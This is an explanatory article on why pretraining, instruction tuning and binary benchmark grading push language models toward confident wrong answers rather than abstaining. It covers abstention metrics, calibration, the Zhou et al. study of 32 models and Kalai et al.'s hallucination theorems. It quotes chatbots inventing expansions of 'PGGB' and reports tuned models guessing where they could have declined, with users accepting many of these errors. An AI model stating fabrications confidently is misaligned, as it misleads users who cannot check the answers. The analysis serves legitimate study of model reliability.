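# Why training and grading push language models from saying "I don't know" toward plausible errors

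## Abstention, wrong answers and how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, using statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a model has no answer to a question, it can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by responding "I don't know". It can also produce a plausible error, which is a wrong answer with the form and tone of a right one. Researchers usually call a plausible error a hallucination when it is stated confidently.

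In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up, and Claude's doesn't match the initials. In *Building pangenome graphs*, Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) use PGGB to mean PanGenome Graph Builder, their software for mapping the variation among several genomes.

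ChatGPT's reply began with the hedge that the letters mean different things in different contexts, but then presented the invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. A careful human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked where the letters came from. Three replies to one question illustrate what a plausible error looks like, but they don't show how often models make one. To find that out, someone has to count, and the result depends a good deal on what they count.

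### From next-word prediction to chatbot

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the program processes a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, made by training Llama 3.1 further, responds to the same words with two sentences about Bush and stops.

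That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on examples of requests and good responses so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses and mark the better one, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. Instruction tuning trains the model towards a given text word by word, whereas RLHF rates whole responses and pushes the model away from bad ones as well as towards good ones. Lambert describes the effect of RLHF as largely stylistic.

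The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. It works like RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. What a model does after these stages when it has no answer depends on the example responses that developers choose, the replies that raters prefer and the outputs that the checking function rewards.

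Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields, and SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Most well-known benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing.

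### Right, wrong or no answer

Binary grading gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. To tell them apart, a grader needs at least three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version of this grading with SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is graded as correct, "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, and "I don't know" or advice to search the internet as not attempted.

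Hedged answers are harder to classify, and the same reply can count as an error in one study and a partial abstention in another. On SimpleQA, a response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, though the model is "not totally sure", counts as incorrect because it contradicts the reference answer despite the hedge. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, would class some such replies as partial abstention. Its example is a model that declines to answer and then suggests what the answer might be. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth outcome, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. An example is answering "25" when the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the correct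 answer is 24.8.

Another language model, given the reference answer, usually sorts the responses. When Wei and colleagues checked 300 of their grader's classifications by hand, they disagreed with two. Sorting is harder when abstention is defined more broadly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts caveats and some partial answers as abstentions, and its automatic judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Small differences between models on such a measure are therefore somewhat suspect.

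### Four measures from three outcomes

Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Model B never abstains, and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Measure | How to compute it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% |
| Total error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 45 ÷ 100 = 45% |
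| Conditional error rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 45 ÷ 45 = 100% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% |

Model B has higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure. Yet the two models could have the same knowledge. If model A had to guess on the 40 questions it declined, and got 5 right and 35 wrong, its results would match model B's. The five lucky guesses would raise its accuracy, and the 35 new errors would not lower it, because accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

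None of the other three measures is sufficient on its own. A model that abstained on all 100 questions would have a total error rate and a conditional error rate of zero, but it would be useless. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100% among attempted questions. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a conditional error rate of 100%, the same as model B, because this rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, regardless of how many there were.

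The terminology is inconsistent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" for the total error rate, while Jackson and colleagues use it for the conditional error rate, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. Model B therefore has a hallucination rate of 45% by the first definition and 100% by the second. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) calls the conditional error rate "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge.

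The ranking of real models also depends on how abstentions are counted. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o abstained on 1.0% of the questions and Claude on 35.0%. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. The comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-4o, since the question writers kept only questions on which at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models had been wrong. This selection affects the accuracy gap between the two models, but hardly affects the difference in how often they abstained.

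On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional error rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 is far ahead on accuracy and Haiku is far ahead on the conditional error rate, but they are nearly level on accuracy among attempted questions, which works out from those figures to about 44% for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku. Which measure should matter depends on the use. Somebody who checks every answer anyway loses little from a wrong one and may prefer the model with more right answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku may suit systems that can pass a question on to a search tool, because a truthful "I don't know" can trigger a search.

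### Confidence and calibration

Outcome counts don't show whether model B had any sign that its 45 wrong answers were doubtful. Finding out requires the model's confidence, which is its own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are right.

The standard example of calibration is weather forecasting, which Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If a forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rained on about 30 of them, the forecasts were well calibrated at that level. Dawid requires the same at every level the forecaster uses. A much weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

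Good calibration does not require knowing the answer. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if 5 of model A's 40 forced guesses would have been right, a well-calibrated model would give the 40 guesses an average confidence of 12.5%. It would still lack the answers, but its low confidence would be a reason to abstain.

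Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence, so that a calibrated model would be right on 75% of the questions where it stated 75%. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. OpenAI's 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage, although they were right more often when they gave higher percentages. One of them, o1-preview, was roughly calibrated when measured by answer frequency. Because the two methods can give different results for the same model, a claim about whether a model is calibrated means little unless the reader knows how the researchers got their probabilities.

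Good calibration does not guarantee abstention. A model may assign an answer 12% confidence and still give it, because declining requires a separate rule about how much confidence is enough. Kalai and colleagues apply this criticism to calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual results, which Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy. A model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error, but a user who ignored the percentages would receive only false answers.

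### Reasons for not answering

So far, "abstention" has meant that a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. Models also decline for other reasons, and a grader that treats them all alike will misread the result. Wen and colleagues distinguish three reasons: the model has too little knowledge or confidence, the question has no definite answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

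Kirichenko and colleagues mainly study unanswerable questions. In one, a dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight, so medical knowledge alone can't determine the dose. Their benchmark also includes questions that nobody can answer yet, that rest on a false premise, that depend on personal viewpoint, that leave unclear what the user wants, or that concern events too recent for the model's training data. Abstaining is the best available response to these questions, so a grader can fairly mark it as right. When the model merely lacks a fact that others know, abstaining is better than inventing an answer but worse than giving the correct one. The PGGB question falls somewhere between these two cases, because the abbreviation may have several expansions and asking for context would have been a good reply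 even from a model that had come across the genomics software.

A refusal on safety grounds is not evidence about what a model has learned, because a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well be able to explain it. If developers tune a model to refuse more such requests, its error rate may fall even if it handles gaps in its knowledge no better. Kirichenko and colleagues treat such refusals as outside their subject because they want to test reasoning about uncertainty.

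Abstaining is also a mistake when the model would have answered correctly. This is called over-abstention, and in the invented figures, model A did this five times. None of the four measures can detect it, because an abstention leaves no answer to check. A researcher has to make the model answer the questions it declined and count the correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues use a broader category, avoidance, than anyone else cited so far. It covers admissions of ignorance, refusals on ethical grounds, and output that doesn't answer the question at all, such as a base model's rambling. They found that avoidance fell and wrong answers increased as developers enlarged language models and tuned them to follow instructions. Some of the avoidance that disappeared was rambling that contained no admission of ignorance.

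## How avoidance fell as models grew and were tuned to follow instructions

Early language models failed so regularly at sums as simple as 20 + 183 that nobody used them as calculators. Later models can add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to trust them with arithmetic. But a model could still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, and perhaps get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead. Zhou and colleagues use this example to explain reliability, by which they mean that a model's errors follow a pattern people can understand and adjust to. By that definition, a model can become much better at addition but less reliable, because its users no longer know when to trust it.

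A study published in *Nature* in September 2024 measured the change across 32 models released between 2020 and mid-2023, so its results describe an older generation of models.

### The models and the questions

The models belong to three families: GPT from OpenAI, LLaMA from Meta and BLOOM from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Each family has raw models, which have only been pretrained, and tuned models, which developers trained further on instructions, human feedback or both. The GPT models are four raw GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and six tuned models, from text-davinci-001 through GPT-3.5-turbo to two versions of GPT-4. The LLaMA models are seven raw models and three tuned for chat. BLOOM comes in six sizes, each with a tuned version called BLOOMz.

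Zhou and colleagues wrote or collected questions in five domains and chose a measure of difficulty for each.

| Domain | Questions | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another city | How little known the given city is |
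| Science | about 1,540 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic science to graduate level | People's judgements of difficulty |
| Transforms | 730 | Extract or rearrange information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Length of the input and output, and how much they differ |

A count of carries can't be compared directly with a count of letters, so the researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions looked and converted every measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people the participants expected to fail. The difficulty is 18 for unscrambling "efe", 35 for adding 24427 and 7120, and 97 for a 16-letter anagram.

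The researchers put every question to every model in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet. They gave the models no standing instructions and set the randomness of the output to zero. The phrasings imitate ordinary requests, and the examples in the paper don't invite the model to abstain. Some discourage abstaining, such as the sample prompts for transforms, which include an instruction to write only the requested output.

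This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the researchers wrote pattern-matching rules to classify each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

### Right and wrong answers both increased

In all three families, accuracy rose as models grew and as developers tuned them. Wrong answers were also more common in the tuned models than in the raw ones. Both could rise because every response is counted as correct, wrong or avoidant. For example, if avoidance falls by 50 percentage points and accuracy rises by 20, wrong answers must rise by 30.

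The shift was largest in the GPT family. Avoidance dropped steeply between ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family but still clear between the earliest and latest models, and Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM followed the same pattern. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, told *Nature* that models now answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect".

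### Size and tuning

GPT-4 differs from the early GPT-3 models in too many ways for us to tell from comparing them whether size or tuning reduced avoidance. We can separate the two effects by comparing tuned and untuned models of the same size. The three text-davinci models are tuned versions of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and have the same number of parameters. The six BLOOMz models and three LLaMA 2 chat models allow even better comparisons, because each has an untuned version with the same size and pretraining.

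Across these families, tuned models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. The BLOOM pairs are especially informative because their tuning was simple. The BLOOMz models went through instruction tuning on a mixture of tasks, with no human ratings or safety training, and this added less than 3% to the text each model had processed. A fairly small amount of training on example tasks and responses therefore seems to be enough to reduce avoidance.

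Avoidance must have fallen as models grew even without tuning, because when Zhou and colleagues plotted the raw models' answers against the computation used in training, correct and wrong answers both increased. Among the tuned models, accuracy improved with size, but wrong answers did not decrease. Tuning appears to have reduced avoidance more sharply than size did, since its effect shows between models of equal size, while the effect of size emerges over a very wide range. The largest BLOOM model took about 300 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

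Comparing raw and tuned models on ordinary requests is complicated because a raw model only continues text and may not treat a request as something to fulfil. The researchers found that davinci and the raw LLaMA models could answer some easy questions, but only when the phrasing was carefully chosen. The averages over 15 phrasings therefore understate what the raw models could do, and some of these models' avoidance was probably due more to unsuitable prompts than to a lack of knowledge.

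### What the early models did instead of answering

Zhou and colleagues write that the raw models tended to produce output that nobody could interpret as an answer. This doesn't mean that early models could recognize their limits and later ones lost that ability. Desmarais (2024), in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, misread the study in roughly this way for Euronews, writing that the earlier models would say they couldn't find an answer or needed more information.

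Suppose someone asks a raw model for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, and it continues with two more quiz questions about Spanish cities. (The question comes from the study, but the reply is invented.) The researchers would count this reply as avoidance, and they would also count "I don't know which cities are that close to Altea". Only the second reply is a considered abstention, in which the model declines because it lacks the answer. The first reply is evasive at best, and it doesn't show whether the model could have named the city.

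When the researchers looked at the kinds of avoidance separately, they found that some of the tuned models' off-topic output had given way to statements that the model didn't know or couldn't tell. They call this a positive trend, but found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

The total for avoidance therefore can't show whether tuning made models less willing to say "I don't know". If a raw model avoided 60 questions out of 100 and admitted ignorance on 2 of them, while its tuned version avoided 10 and admitted ignorance on 6, avoidance would have fallen by 50 questions, but honest admissions of ignorance would have tripled. These numbers are made up, and they may make the tuned models look better than they are.

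Even so, rambling protects users in a way that a plausible error doesn't. Someone who asks for a city and gets a worksheet can see that the model has failed, and will look elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore call avoidance a buffer, and worry that users who lose it will trust models too much at first and be let down later.

### Avoidance did not follow difficulty

A model that abstained for good reasons would abstain most often on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Accuracy fell as questions got harder in nearly every combination of model and domain, so models should have avoided answering harder questions more often.

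Avoidance mostly didn't rise with question difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found only scattered, weak correlations between the two, in the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science, and in a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In other cases avoidance increased at first, then levelled off while the questions kept getting harder. It rarely grew faster than the share of wrong answers. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou contrasts this with people, who tend to hold back on problems beyond their ability. This result seems more damaging than the overall drop in avoidance, because it doesn't depend on how much of the early avoidance was rambling. The tuned models could understand requests well but still showed little tendency to decline those they would get wrong.

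Even among the easiest questions, there was almost no range of difficulty in which a model made no errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any domain, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. This is a considerable exception because GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study and science questions are closer to everyday use than 100-digit sums.

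Even the easier locality questions may be ones that most people couldn't answer. The question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92, meaning that survey participants expected about 92 people in 100 to get it wrong, even though Toronto is well known. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty values run high in some domains because most of their participants were not experts. The finding that models make mistakes on easy questions is more persuasive for anagrams, where the easiest items are three-letter words and the GPT models still got some wrong.

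### Whether people notice the wrong answers

Errors do less harm if users catch them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people recruited through the research platform Prolific to mark the models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to choose "unsure". They were most interested in wrong responses that people marked as correct.

People typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's account of the survey. They were not noticeably more suspicious of answers to harder questions. Even when they recognised that a question was difficult and could say they were unsure, they often accepted a wrong answer. Hernández-Orallo concluded that people "are not able to supervise these models".

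That is a little too strong as a generalization. By the same figures, participants did not accept 60% to 90% of the wrong answers, and they did better when they could check the response. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions, or to anagrams over a wider range of difficulty. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with the letters in the puzzle. Checking a claim about the largest city near Altea requires a map and population figures, and checking a graduate-level chemistry answer requires roughly a chemist's knowledge.

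The participants were mostly non-experts who earned £9 an hour, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Experts would catch more errors in their own field, and so might people who needed the answer for a real purpose. But the participants knew their task was to judge whether responses were right, whereas someone using a chatbot for something else may not be looking for mistakes.

### Did the models become less reliable?

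Zhou and colleagues claim in their paper's title that larger and more instructable models "become less reliable", and they base this on six indicators, not only on the number of wrong answers. Three indicators separate correct responses from all others. The other three separate wrong responses from all others, and so treat avoidance as a kind of success. Zhou and colleagues call a response "prudent" if it is either correct or avoidant.

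| Indicator | What it measures | Tuned models compared with raw ones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | Correct responses as a share of all responses | Higher |
| Stability of correctness | Whether a response stays correct, or stays not correct, under a new phrasing | Higher |
| Match between correctness and difficulty | How close the model comes to getting everything right up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it | Lower |
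| Prudent share | Correct and avoidant responses as a share of all responses | Lower |
| Stability of prudence | Whether a response stays prudent, or stays wrong, under a new phrasing | Higher |
| Match between prudence and difficulty | The same step-like pattern, for prudent responses | About the same |

Tuned models did better on three indicators and worse on two. In its press statement, the university is more careful than the paper's title, saying that reliability got worse "considering certain aspects". But later in the statement, co-author Wout Schellaert says that models "are becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view".

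The match between correctness and difficulty can also fall when a model improves. Suppose an early model answers ten questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, and gets only the first three right, which is a perfect match. A later model gets the same three right and also questions 5, 7 and 9. It does at least as well on every question, but its match is worse because its errors are now scattered among its successes. This makes it harder for a user to know where to trust the model. Most people would still choose the later model, and few would call it less reliable in the ordinary sense of the word.

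The paper also relies on the conditional error rate (wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct), which rose strongly. A rise in this rate doesn't by itself show that a model made more errors. In the invented figures below, each model is asked 100 questions. Both later models have a much higher rate than the early one, but one makes fewer errors than the early model and the other makes more.

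| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 ÷ 80 = 38% |
| Later model with fewer errors | 75 | 5 | 20 | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |
| Later model with more errors | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 ÷ 55 = 91% |

The model with 75 correct answers is an improvement for almost anyone, and it makes ten fewer errors than the early model. It would look worse if judged by its conditional error rate alone, which doubles only because the model has so few questions left on which to abstain.

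The study's results look more like the bottom row. In GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, wrong answers made up a larger share of all responses for tuned models than for raw ones, so the claim of more errors does not depend on the choice of denominator. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, Lexin Zhou attributes a substantial rise in errors to newer models rarely avoiding questions beyond their competence.

The case is weaker among the tuned models. Zhou and colleagues report that the most powerful one in each family did no better than the others on the prudent share, with many fluctuations and no clear upward trend. This is evidence that more capable chatbots had stopped improving on this measure, but not that each new chatbot made more errors than the one before.

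The title is accurate in the paper's sense of reliability, and total errors did rise from raw to tuned models. It is less clear that the change left anyone much worse off. The raw models made fewer errors partly because they failed to answer, and few people would have used them for these tasks.

### Critics and newer models

By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Meta had released Llama 3. Three of the four researchers who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) mentioned the age of the models tested. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, thought o1 might reduce some of the problems because OpenAI had trained it to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. He also objected to the tasks, arguing that anagrams, long additions and distances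 between cities are particularly hard for language models and that not many people use the models for such things.

Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, expected the study's conclusions to apply to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which use much the same approach as the models it tested. He was less sure they would apply to o1. When he tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, he saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

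In an online document that accompanies the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B, and concluded that all the problems persisted. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". To examine avoidance, they drew questions from the hardest 1% in each domain. The models gave wrong answers where they could have declined, and o1-mini spent 103 seconds on one question before getting it wrong.

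The paper calls these examples anecdotal. They show that the four models sometimes gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained, but not how often. Haya Coll's test has the same weakness, and it looked at right answers rather than abstention. Both checks can be accurate, since a model may solve many more problems than GPT-4 did and still not decline the ones it can't solve.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gives a better measure of how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstains. Claude abstained about a third of the time, while GPT-4o hardly ever did. The failures that Zhou and colleagues collected from Claude are genuine, but they come from extremely hard tasks and are a poor guide to its behaviour on factual questions. Since both models are large and tuned, the difference between them also makes it doubtful that size and tuning must eliminate abstention. Zhou and colleagues allow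 for this, suggesting that the effects may come from developers' aims of achieving high benchmark scores and building models that always have something meaningful to say.

One of the co-authors, Moros-Daval, has since worked on restoring abstention. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a procedure that estimates the model's confidence in each answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the confidence is below a chosen level, such as 80%. She has tried several levels on a LLaMA model doing additions. She writes that most work of this kind aims for the highest overall accuracy and ignores whether the model abstains on questions that users would find trivial. She wants to take difficulty into account, so that on easy questions people can count on getting either a correct answer or "I don't know".

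## Why pretraining produces plausible falsehoods

Tuning can't be the whole explanation for plausible errors, because the raw models that Zhou and colleagues tested also gave wrong answers. The internet is full of mistakes, and a model trained to imitate it will repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining would push a model towards stating falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true.

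*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts. It uses the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. When someone types such a sentence on a phone, "sandwich" and "salad" are both useful suggestions after "tuna", and a good predictor gives each a fair probability. If the same predictor writes text by picking words according to its probabilities, it will produce sentences about who ate what, where and when. Nearly all of them will be false, because they can describe far more lunches than people actually ate.

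### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by comparing writing with the easier task of classifying a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are drawn at random from all plausible false statements. Abstentions count as valid, since "I don't know" makes no false claim.

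Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The researchers count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and as an error otherwise. The theorem connects the classifier's mistakes to the share of false statements the model produces when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

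|V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

Suppose a body of text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often and always gives the correct date. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 36,400. Each also has two valid statements, the true date and "I don't know", so |V| is 200. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays. For the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so each statement of a date has a probability of 1 in 36,500. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 36,400, so the classifier rejects all of these statements, including the 20 true ones.

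The classifier therefore gets a fifth of the true statements wrong and none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model puts 80% of its probability above the threshold, the same share as the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% minus 200/36,400, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because it writes about the unfamiliar people a fifth of the time and guesses the right date once in 365 tries.

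The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. In the example, these make up 20% of the real text, so about 20% of a calibrated model's output must also fall below the threshold. There are at most |V| valid statements there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so very little of that output can be valid and the rest must be false.

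The model could avoid all these errors by abstaining on the 20 unfamiliar people. All of its output, both the 80 learned birthdays and the 20 abstentions, would then be above the threshold, compared with 80% of the text. That makes δ 20%, which puts the bound below zero. So the theorem allows a model that never makes a false statement, but if such a model has gaps in its knowledge, its probabilities must differ from those of the text it learned from.

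### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining discourages abstaining. Developers train the model to minimise cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually appeared. In the birthday example, real text about an unfamiliar person always gives a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of about 5.9 on that date (using natural logarithms). A model that abstains 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 8.2. A model that always abstains has an infinite loss, because it gives the true date a probability of zero. Guessing therefore has a lower loss than abstaining, even though the guess is false 364 times out of 365.

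Kalai and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect a small δ. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is the model's share above the threshold minus the text's share, a difference whose absolute value is δ. If the model puts 90% of its output above the threshold and the text puts 80% there, the slope is 0.1, so making *s* slightly smaller would reduce the loss. Once training has reached a minimum, no such improvement remains, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

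This argument is about ideal training, and there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but on multiple-choice questions with four options. Kalai and Vempala use the same chart and note that their theory concerns a different kind of calibration, over the statements a model generates. However, the theorem requires only weak calibration, since even a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

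Adding plenty of abstentions to the training text may not fix the problem, because a calibrated model would copy how often the text abstains, and this needn't match the gaps in its own knowledge. Suppose 30% of the text about a person's birthday amounts to "I don't know". In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that would abstain about this person 30% of the time, whether or not it had seen the birthday. If it hadn't, it would make up a date the other 70% of the time.

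### Facts that appear only once

When OpenAI researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays are close to what "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls arbitrary facts, whose correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, so no pattern in the data helps to predict them. A model that hasn't seen the answer has to guess, so to predict the error rate we need to know how much the training text leaves out.

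Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text itself, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 species appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is because if we remove one record at random and treat it as the next bird, it belongs to a new species only if it was the sole record of that species, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 records. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the missing mass.

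For training text, the equivalent estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions the text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. Kalai and Vempala, who call these one-off facts "monofacts", proved the original result for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. The newer theorem includes prompts and abstentions. It guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that

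error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays this is 364.

Training can't depend on answers the text never gives, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The classifier's expected misclassification rate on an unseen question is then one half, whatever it does with the question. The first theorem doubles this rate, so the error rate should be roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

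According to both OpenAI's version of the paper and the version in *Nature*, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the formula gives the following minimum error rates.

| Training examples about birthdays | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
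|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

"At least 20%" is therefore rounded and applies to large samples. Even with unlimited data, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is only about 19.5%. Both versions of the paper have the same constants, and the supplement explains where they come from. The 2 in 2/|E| appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The 35 is rounded up from 34.2.

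The low figure for a million examples is a guaranteed minimum, and the actual error rate may be higher. One of the supplement's intermediate results puts the missing mass within about 1.1 percentage points of the singleton rate at that sample size, so much of the 11.8-point deduction probably comes from a conservative proof. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate. With a million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, that means an error rate of at most 21.2%. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore achieve roughly the error rate the slogan suggests, but the theorem doesn't prove that every model trained on a million examples has an error rate that high.

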